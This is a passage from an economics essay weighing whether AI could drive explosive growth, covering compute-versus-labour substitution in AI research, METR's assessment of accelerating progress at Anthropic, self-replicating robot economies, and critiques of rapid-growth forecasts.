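The number of mathematical problems solved does not measure economic output. Engineers can use the equations of fluid flow to design aircraft without settling every mathematical question about those equations, so a new theorem may not make aircraft cheaper to build. Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true, which takes time even when AI finds the proof quickly.

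### Software

Software is a better test of economic effects because companies sell it, but faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to many more products. Suppose coding is 40 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it three times as fast while nothing else speeds up. By Amdahl's law, the company could then release 1.36 times as many products. Even if coding were instant, it could release only 1.67 times as many.

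A Cobb–Douglas function in which coding has a 28 percent share gives the same 1.36-fold gain when coding becomes three times as fast, but it puts no ceiling on further gains. It is therefore impossible to tell from this first gain alone whether there is a limit.

The amount of code is also a poor measure of useful software. Developers told to produce more may split their work into smaller changes. If the share of faulty changes stays constant, twice as many changes also mean twice as many faulty ones to fix.

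Review is one of several things that can keep extra code from becoming extra products, even without a physical bottleneck. Suppose a programmer needs four hours to write a change and a colleague needs one hour to check it. A team with 400 working hours a week completes 80 changes. If AI writes the code instantly, the team still completes only 80 if it keeps setting aside 80 hours for checking, but it completes 400 if everyone switches to checking. Review is cognitive work, so AI may eventually take it over, but companies first have to trust AI to approve its own code.

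Some tests also take time. To learn whether customers prefer a new checkout page, a shop has to wait until enough of them have used it. A fault that appears only after a program has run for a week takes a week to find, unless engineers can simulate that run in less time.

Demand is another limit. People have only so many hours a day to use software, so doubling the number of apps does not double their use. The job market gives a hint of this limit. Oettl cites a 2026 Federal Reserve study by Crane and Soto, which found about 500,000 fewer coders than expected from the trend before large language models. The number of coders had not fallen, but its growth had slowed markedly. If AI caused the slowdown, demand for software has not grown fast enough to make up for the labour that AI saves.

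The same study found that the paths of early-career and senior developers diverged sharply after language models arrived. Oettl connects this with work by Garicano and colleagues (2026) on how easily the tasks in a job can be separated. Junior coders mostly write code to a specification, which AI can take over. Senior developers also decide how a program should be structured and what different people need from it, which is harder to separate from the rest of their job.

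The ceiling formula leaves out limits such as review and demand, so gains in the next few years could fall short of the ceiling even in industries that need few machines or materials.

### Compute in AI research

AI research resembles software development because researchers spend much of their time writing code. But it also needs physical inputs. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it, which takes chips and electricity as well as time.

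*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between compute used to train the final model, compute used for experiments and compute used to run AI researchers. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, so more cognitive work can mean fewer experiments.

AI can already save some compute. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. It is still unclear how far such discoveries can go with a fixed supply of chips. If research labour and compute are substitutes, AI systems doing research could keep speeding up progress on existing chips as long as ideas did not become too hard to find. The supply of chips would limit that progress if labour and compute are complements.

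### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, and σ measures how strongly companies responded by using more compute per employee.

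The first calculation measures compute in raw processing power and gives a σ of 2.58. The second replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers are perfect complements.

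The same facts can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company with the same staff uses 380 times as much of it for research. Measured in raw compute, σ is about 2.58, because use rose much more than the price fell. But suppose the company's largest model has also become 380 times as big. The company can then run only as many full-scale experiments as before, and each costs 38 times as much relative to wages. Measured in full-scale experiments, σ is zero, because the company still runs the same number at the higher price.

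Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations in several ways:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

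Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but in the fifth row, which prices chips differently, the first estimate falls from above one to just below it. The standard error is about 0.1, so the value could also be one. Pricing chips this way therefore removes the evidence that compute and labour are substitutes.

The second estimate has a more serious problem. AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, a ratio they took from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under this assumption, every company could run a third of a full-scale experiment every year. Because that figure never changes, the estimate depends on how staff numbers moved with wages, chip prices and model size. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

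A σ of zero is also hard to reconcile with the progress AI has made. If the number of full-scale experiments stayed flat and nothing could replace them, the effective amount of research did not grow. Yet Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. The same amount of research could keep delivering such gains only if ideas were not getting harder to find. That would be very unusual, so small experiments probably taught researchers a good deal.

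But the σ estimate of 2.58 is no more reliable. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not change the result, yet it changes it enormously. The 2025 data therefore do not settle whether compute and research labour are complements.

### How soon would compute run short?

Tom Davidson, who worked on the Davidson and colleagues simulation, argued in a 2025 post that compute would hold back AI research only late in an acceleration. Whether he is right depends heavily on how far σ is below one. The table uses the CES formula to show how much research speeds up when research labour grows but compute does not. It assumes that labour and compute each make up half of research costs at the start and that researchers never duplicate one another's work.

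| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

Compute limits research almost immediately if σ is 0.5, but if σ is 0.9, research could become many times faster before the limit mattered, and AI might be unrecognisable by then. With ten times the labour, the results for a σ of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 are nearly the same, so we could learn little from the early stage of an acceleration about where it would stop.

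The other part of the case for a late limit is that researchers can find ways round a shortage of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that they could predict large-scale results more accurately from small experiments, use better software to run each experiment with less compute, switch to methods that rely less on compute, or find improvements that need no experiments at all. An AI with excellent judgement might also waste fewer runs on poor ideas, just as better molecule design could reduce the number of clinical trials needed.

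Small experiments can mislead, though. The same paper gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its gains are large at high levels of training compute but relatively small at low levels, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models could have underrated it.

Reducing the compute that experiments need may not help much either. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms raise the effective compute available for experiments and for the final model in the same proportion. If researchers want to test ideas on models as capable as their best one, each test will need as much computing power as before, because the best model improves along with the algorithms. This argument is weaker for ideas that researchers can test on last year's model, because those tests do need less compute as algorithms improve.

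Davidson's argument is plausible if σ is near one, which nobody has shown. Compute has also grown rapidly, so it is hard to know how much researchers could have achieved without that growth. Some of the gains that economists credit to better algorithms may have depended on larger models.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

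Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

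METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This surprised some people who follow the field closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

If AI caused most of a doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

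1. A model's capabilities depend on both its algorithms and its training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
2. Better algorithms require both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally in a Cobb–Douglas function and compute stays on its old path, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
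3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate. But they may misjudge their own speed, and Cotra's second step assumes that σ is exactly one.

Without that assumption, the same reasoning gives a rough test of σ. When labour and compute each make up half of research costs, unlimited labour can at most double the speed of research at a σ of 0.5. If algorithms really are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast and AI labour alone is responsible, σ must be at least about 0.6. That would rule out the strictest view of compute limits, but at a σ of 0.6 the ceiling could still be only slightly above the current speed.

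This test fails if Anthropic also ran many more experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that does not rule out compute for experiments as a cause. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, since extra ideas are of little use if nobody can test them.

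Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI quadruples effective labour and Anthropic quadruples research compute to match, progress becomes four times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55 percent of that speedup. If METR's 80 percent includes both effects, AI labour accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration and the extra chips account for 36 percent.

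It is unknown whether Anthropic increased its research compute that much. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments can't serve customers. If the company could add only a little compute, AI labour deserves more of the credit for the progress. But Tadepalli is right that the distinction between AI labour and compute matters. A company may buy chips because AI has made them more useful, but the resulting progress still depends on a physical input.

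*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. This may mean that Anthropic can do more with its present chips, or that it expects to get more of them. Readers can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. During the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving models and making them safe.

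The assessment is therefore good evidence that progress can speed up while training compute grows no faster than before. It doesn't show how fast Anthropic would progress with a fixed supply of chips, and a limit could still appear after a year of acceleration. The scores also come from tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate than most work.

### A newer estimate of the feedback

Two months before the METR assessment, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, or able to keep accelerating without more people or compute. They calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate the actual increase at about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared.

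A gain of 9 percent per point makes research 2.4 times as productive over ten points, while 15 percent makes it four times as productive. The shortfall does not contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic can speed up while it also adds chips and staff, even if the feedback from AI alone would fade. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and say that the feedback has been getting stronger, so it could soon pass the threshold. Their paper, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, still treats compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck.

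Another recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), studies when AI can replace human researchers but deliberately leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments. Its results therefore don't show whether a chip shortage would stop an acceleration that the model otherwise allows.

Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI will improve quickly at the narrow skills AI research needs, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at tasks across the wider economy. A program can measure an algorithm's speed instantly, but evaluating a new way of running a hospital takes longer. AI research could then accelerate for years with little effect on the supply of houses or medical care.

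Better data could settle some of these questions. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does and how they allocate compute.

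Even complete accounts would not separate the effects of labour, compute and AI's abilities, because all three grow together. An experiment could. A company could give randomly chosen research teams twice the usual compute for six months, give others more capable AI assistants, and give a third group both. If better assistants help much more when a team also has extra compute, the two are strong complements. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly.

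## Whether intelligence can replace or multiply physical inputs

A shortage of chips limits AI research only until manufacturers make more chips. Construction crews, machines and materials limit the rest of the economy in much the same way, so the gain from abundant cognitive work depends on how fast their supply can grow. Economists who expect modest gains generally assume this supply will keep growing by a few percent a year. People who expect explosive growth think AI will either get far more out of each machine and worker or run factories that build more machines without human help.

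Both sides can agree that physical inputs are the bottleneck. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, physical capital such as compute and robots becomes the slowest-growing essential input once AI can do every valuable task, and output then grows at the same rate as that capital. But the economy would be very different if that capital doubled every year instead of every 20 years, as the American capital stock does now.

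### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, uses this example to argue that economists should study the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five factors that limit those returns:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
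- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Complexity. Even a brilliant forecaster can't predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- Human constraints. Laws, habits and governments have held back inventions that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre.

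Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to limit AI severely at first and less over time, because AI can find ways around most of them. For example, it might develop tests on cells in a dish that replace experiments on live animals. He also thinks AI's ability to improve itself will matter less than people might imagine, because these factors will limit what smarter AI can do.

This is close to what Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model implies for the short run. But Amodei expects the weak links to stop limiting output, and his forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth requires many of them to do so within years rather than decades. The essay gives reasons to expect this in biology but does not estimate it for the whole economy.

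### Better use of machines and materials

Many machines stand idle most of the time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow. It uses a working week of about 40 hours in American construction and 46 in mining. A week has 168 hours, so in principle a crane could do four times as much work. But running it at night would require a night crew, which scheduling software can't supply.

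Better management could raise output without longer hours. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and they suppose that AI could bring the others up to that level. The studies they draw on find large gaps between firms in the same industry. But some of the gap comes from better equipment, which they acknowledge AI planning could improve only slowly, and some probably comes from better locations and stronger brands.

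Firms can also replace scarce materials. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Engineers have long known this, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. AI could find less obvious replacements and redesign products around them. But each replacement saves only one material, and an aluminium power line still needs pylons and workers to build them.

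### Simulation in place of experiments

If a computer can predict the result of an experiment, nobody has to run the experiment. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the best example so far. But it was trained on structures that laboratories had already measured, so a good simulation may need a lot of experimental data first.

Amodei puts more weight on new methods than on simulation. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Genome sequencing is an example. Its cost has fallen so far that a laboratory can now read thousands of times as much DNA on the same budget. An invention like that multiplies physical inputs instead of replacing them.

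Amodei argues that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. He points out that the same few people tend to make them, and that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

CRISPR is good evidence that clever people overlook valuable ideas. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up, because we know only in hindsight that this odd finding about bacteria would prove useful when thousands of others did not. Researchers who succeed repeatedly may also do so partly because they have better laboratories. The clinical trials that follow a discovery would still take years.

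Even perfect reasoning adds little to forecasts of chaotic systems. If small errors double every two days, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days.

### AI directing unskilled workers

A former accountant who takes a job as an electrician's assistant could wear a phone with a camera while an AI system watches and explains which cable to connect. This would not require any advance in robotics, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to be the first stage of what they call an industrial explosion. They estimate three gains in physical output:

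| Source of the gain | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Average workers become as productive as the best | 2 |
| Average firms become as well run as the best | 3 |
| Former office workers take physical jobs | 2 |
| All three, rounded down | 10 |

The first multiple comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the best workers, those three standard deviations above the mean, produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Only about one worker in 700 is that good if performance follows a bell curve. Some of them are probably stronger or more dexterous than their colleagues, which advice through an earpiece can't change. Davidson and Hadshar cite no trial in which AI direction produced such gains, and they describe their work as a rough note.

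The estimate also conflicts with most of the evidence on σ. Excluding the people who change jobs, it implies that intelligence alone could raise output from the same workers and machines about sixfold. If cognitive work accounts for a third of costs, the CES ceiling is that high only when σ is about 0.8, but most of the capital–labour evidence puts σ between 0.3 and 0.7.

Even a much smaller effect would be valuable, because output rises considerably more if former office workers become as productive in physical jobs as experienced workers. AI instruction could plausibly close much of this productivity gap, since knowledge is most of what newcomers lack.

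### Spending on digital goods

Customers could also avoid physical scarcity by spending more on digital goods. Suppose a household spends half its income on digital goods, and their price falls by 99 percent while other prices and its income stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between digital and other goods is 0.5, the household becomes 3.3 times as well off. If σ is 1, it becomes 10 times as well off, and if σ is 2, about 50 times.

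The last two cases hold only if the share of income people spend on digital goods does not fall as prices collapse. The falling share spent on computers suggests that it will fall. A household that already has more films than it can watch gains little from another million, and will probably put the money it saves toward a bigger house or a holiday.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Alex Imas described a "relational sector" of goods and services that customers value partly because a human was involved. Some people, for example, will pay far more for a concert than for a perfect recording. If this sector grows as people get richer, human time will remain scarce even where machines could do the job.

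### Robots that build robots

The gains so far are mostly one-time increases in what a given set of workers and machines can produce. Robots could have a more lasting effect by removing the limit on the number of workers. Today, a new factory is of little use without workers to staff it. But if robots can run factories, mines and power stations and build more robots, an economy can double its machines and its workforce together. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, concludes that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth even if machines never improved.

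The growth rate then depends on how quickly the physical stock can reproduce itself:

Growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

Davidson and Hadshar use figures for American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, or 48 cents per dollar of capital. If robots replaced the workers at no cost, all output went into new capital and 8 percent of capital wore out each year, the capital stock would grow by 40 percent a year and double in about two years. If only half the output were reinvested, the stock would grow by 16 percent a year and double in under five years.

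Robots cost money, but they can work at night, and Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make factories two to four times as productive, so they estimate that the number of robots could initially double in about a year. In a second method, they assume a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens the payback time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human planning brings it back to a year or less. In one passage of their appendix, they write "a few years" instead. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

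Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In the economy as a whole, output has to double about three times before costs halve. If the same were true of robots, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on, so the total time would never exceed six years. Some limit would stop this acceleration, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the final one to be energy. They suggest that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but robots would also have to build power stations, which animals don't.

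### A calculation from industry accounts

Manufacturing is only part of an economy, and a robot factory needs steel, electricity and roads from other industries. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, takes account of this with the US government's input–output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) The calculation has three steps:

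1. For each industry, add up the materials, equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of output, and how fast the equipment and buildings wear out.
2. Replace the workers with robots and compute, and add their cost.
3. Find the mix of industries in which all of them can grow together at the fastest possible rate.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do the last step. The resulting economy makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, with few consumer goods. If its factories run for long hours, as they would in a national emergency, the doubling times are as follows:

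| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robots and compute replace all workers | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 2.2 years |

These times assume 2017 production methods. Binder's central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* is four to eight months with methods better suited to robots, before allowing for consumption.

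*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* uses energy output as a rough measure of the size of the economy. If half of output is invested and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output would double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. The first doubling would take longer because today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many other things.

Mining adds little to these doubling times because it makes up only about 1 percent of output. Oil is a bigger problem, since an economy that grew fourfold with present methods would largely exhaust it. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would bring doubling times closer to two years.

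Advanced chips may be a more serious limit. Readers of Binder's first post objected that chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital a robot economy needs, but acknowledged that the tables could miss a chip bottleneck because they group chips into a larger sector. This objection deserves more weight than chips' share of spending suggests, because a shortage in a small industry can still delay all the others.

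Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. An economy can grow for a while by building factories that build factories, but investors normally expect someone to buy a final product. Binder answers that demand would last a long time, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Rival countries might also keep investing for military reasons. That answer is convincing for the first few doublings if poor people have the income to buy the goods.

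Binder's calculation is strong evidence that materials and construction times alone would not limit an automated economy's growth to 3 percent a year. But it assumes that machines can do all the work, which is the most disputed point.

### What robots cost and can do

Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500 and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. In 2025 Davidson and Hadshar put the usual price of humanoid robots at $30,000 to $150,000. A $30,000 robot that ran nonstop and matched a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if it worked at a quarter of human speed for 12 hours a day, it would pay for itself in 11 months.

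Price is therefore not the main obstacle. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and language models can control robot arms and fly drones, but renovating a bathroom takes hundreds of different movements in a cramped space that no robot has encountered before. Binder argues that robots lack good control rather than good bodies. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. So machines can do much skilled physical work when a person controls them, though often slowly and at great expense.

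Manufacturers would also have to make many more humanoid robots. They had made fewer than 100,000 by 2025. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that they could make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand surged. Ten million robots working around the clock could replace about 40 million people, if each worked as well and as fast as a person.

### Moravec's paradox and the gap between mental and physical work

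Moravec's paradox, the observation that arithmetic is easier to automate than walking, is the main reason to expect robots to arrive much later than artificial office workers. A computer needs one operation to add two numbers, while a human brain may use the equivalent of billions. The brain has the advantage in seeing and moving, which feel effortless because evolution has devoted a large part of the brain to them.

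*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) builds this difference into a growth model. In the model, replacing an hour of human cognitive work takes 10^14 computer operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. The world's compute grows by about 22 percent a year, so AI can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92. Between those dates, people in physical jobs keep about half of all income.

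The 80 years follow directly from two assumptions: how much more compute physical work needs, and how fast compute grows. Bara's own sources would allow a ratio anywhere from 100 to 10 million, so the calibration uses the highest value. The growth rate is low too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites an Epoch AI figure that the compute used for leading AI models doubles every six months. The table shows how the gap changes:

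| Extra compute that physical work needs | Compute grows 22% a year | Compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 times | 46 years | 7 years |
| 10 million times | 81 years | 12 years |

Compute can't keep doubling every six months for long without an enormous increase in chip production, so the times in the last column are probably too short. Bara's dates are also unreliable, because the paper gives the world's capacity as 10^22 operations per second but then uses the same number as operations per year. With the correct conversion, there would be enough compute for the physical work in the example in about 6 years instead of 92.

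Binder assumes that a physical worker's brain takes no more compute to replace than an office worker's. In that case, the data-centre equipment costs about $3,000 per worker. With Bara's figure for physical work, it would cost about $900,000. If computing prices keep halving every two years, that cost would take 16 years to fall to about $3,000.

Capable robots need training data as well as compute. Davidson and Hadshar note that companies have huge amounts of data on how people do office work, while recording physical tasks is expensive, so they expect physical automation to come later. A delay of several years seems likely, but nobody has measured it. Bara's figure of 80 years and Binder's view that robots would follow quickly both rest on little evidence about real robots.

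### The case for explosive growth

Explosive growth usually means about 30 percent a year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years. Moll and Imas quote a higher forecast from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to plan for the economy doubling repeatedly in the 2030s. They interpret this as 100 percent growth a year.

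*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how such growth can arise even when tasks are complements. In the model, machines can do tasks up to a level of complexity that rises over time. Suppose machines can supply twice as much work as people. If they can do only half of all tasks, the number of workers limits output. If they can do more than two thirds, people can do the remaining tasks with time to spare. An extra machine then adds as much output as an extra worker, so the economy can grow simply by building machines.

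As machines multiply, they have to take over more tasks to keep human labor from becoming scarce again. If machines can do 95 percent of tasks, added machines keep their full value until they supply 19 times as much work as people. Binder likewise says that an economy in which people still do one task in 20 could grow twentyfold before it ran short of human labor.

In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines take over every task within either 5 or 20 years. Growth is about ten times as fast as in a scenario that continues past trends, especially in the five-year case, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. But the dates of full automation are assumptions based on a 2023 guess by Geoffrey Hinton. The basic model also concentrates on cognitive tasks and treats all capital as interchangeable. When they add a resource that nobody can produce, such as minerals, growth can end in stagnation.

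Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons to expect growth to speed up by a factor of about ten. AI workers can multiply much faster than people. Automating many tasks quickly would itself cause a large jump in output. And an AI workforce would restore increasing returns to scale.

Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains the reasoning behind increasing returns. Doubling all the factories and workers should double output, because the economy could run two copies of everything. Any number of people can also use the same idea. If an economy doubles its factories and workers and also finds ideas that make them 10 percent more productive, output rises to 2.2 times its original level. Today a country can't use its extra income to double its workforce, but it could if AI and robots did the work.

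Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that none decisively rules out explosive growth. In a more cautious version of their abstract, for *Explosive growth from AI automation*, they call explosive growth plausible but high confidence in it unwarranted, and list physical bottlenecks among the open questions. Both versions assume AI that can broadly replace human labour.

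Epoch AI's GATE model links investment in compute to automation and automation to growth. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* reports that the model can produce growth rates of around 30 percent a year. Like the results of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, this figure follows from a set of assumptions and does not indicate how likely those assumptions are to be true.

### Moll and Imas's reply

Moll and Imas accept this theory. In their September 2026 essay, they write that a slightly extended version of a growth model they teach undergraduates can produce an explosion, because replacing labour with capital removes the bottleneck. They also expect AI's abilities to keep improving extremely fast. Their objection is that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five things to happen together:

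- Automation spreads quickly through the entire economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

If each of the five had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. But they are not independent, because AI good enough to automate the whole economy quickly would probably automate much of research too. The chance of all five is therefore higher than the product of their separate chances.

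The fifth condition isn't strictly necessary either, because in Binder's calculation physical output doubles every year or two with no new technology beyond the robots themselves. The first two conditions are much harder to do without. If most people still work in places robots can't handle, such as kindergartens, hospitals and houses under renovation, abundant factory goods would become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, as in Baumol's cost disease.

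Moll and Imas say that their baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year is not a forecast and that the uncertainty around it is enormous. They also warn that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI. Binder makes a similar point about robots, giving his growth rates in physical output rather than GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse.

In August 2026 Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who all expect fast growth. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its peak as of a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The fast-growth side has staked $60,000 against the other side's $240,000, so it gains on average if the chance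 of such growth is above 20 percent.

The odds don't mean that either side believes the chance is 20 percent. The result also won't settle whether Moll and Imas's baseline is right, because Moll and Ho would win even if the economy grew by 14 percent a year, which would double it in just over five years.

### Four separate disagreements

The forecasts differ because people disagree about four quantities, which the next table varies one at a time. The first row holds physical inputs fixed and assumes unlimited cognitive work with a one-third cost share. The second row assumes a σ near zero and lets displaced workers move. The last two rows show only the physical stock.

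| Disagreement | Cautious assumption | Result | Bold assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ between cognitive work and physical inputs | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 0.7 | 2.6 times |
| Share of work automated | One third | 1.5 times | 95% | 20 times |
| Growth of physical capital over 15 years | 3.4% a year | 1.7 times | Doubles every 2 years | 181 times |
| Start of two-year doublings, stock in 2041 | 2040 | 1.4 times | 2030 | 45 times |

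The elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work, σ, matters most if AI stays in offices and data centres, because it then determines whether better management and design can save much labour and material. It matters far less once robots can reproduce themselves, because both kinds of work become abundant.

The share of work automated explains much of the gap between the best-known forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's productivity gain of 0.71 percent over ten years with scenarios by Korinek in which GDP grows by 18 percent a year. Acemoglu's calculation covers labour worth 2.6 percent of GDP, while Korinek's scenarios involve more automation.

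The growth of physical capital has the largest effect in the table. Capital grows slowly today partly because there are not enough workers to use much more of it. Past investment rates are therefore a good guide only for an economy without capable robots, which is what the cautious assumption describes. The same country could later fit the bold assumption if it gains such robots.

People who agree on almost everything else disagree about timing. Moll and Imas make no claims about 2080, and Binder thinks a few years' delay in adoption matters little when AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2050. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps' starting beliefs keep them from agreeing, even when they have a financial incentive to do so. If robots that can do all physical work arrive in 2036, Moll will have won his bet in 2034, and Binder could still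 be right about how fast the economy grows after that.
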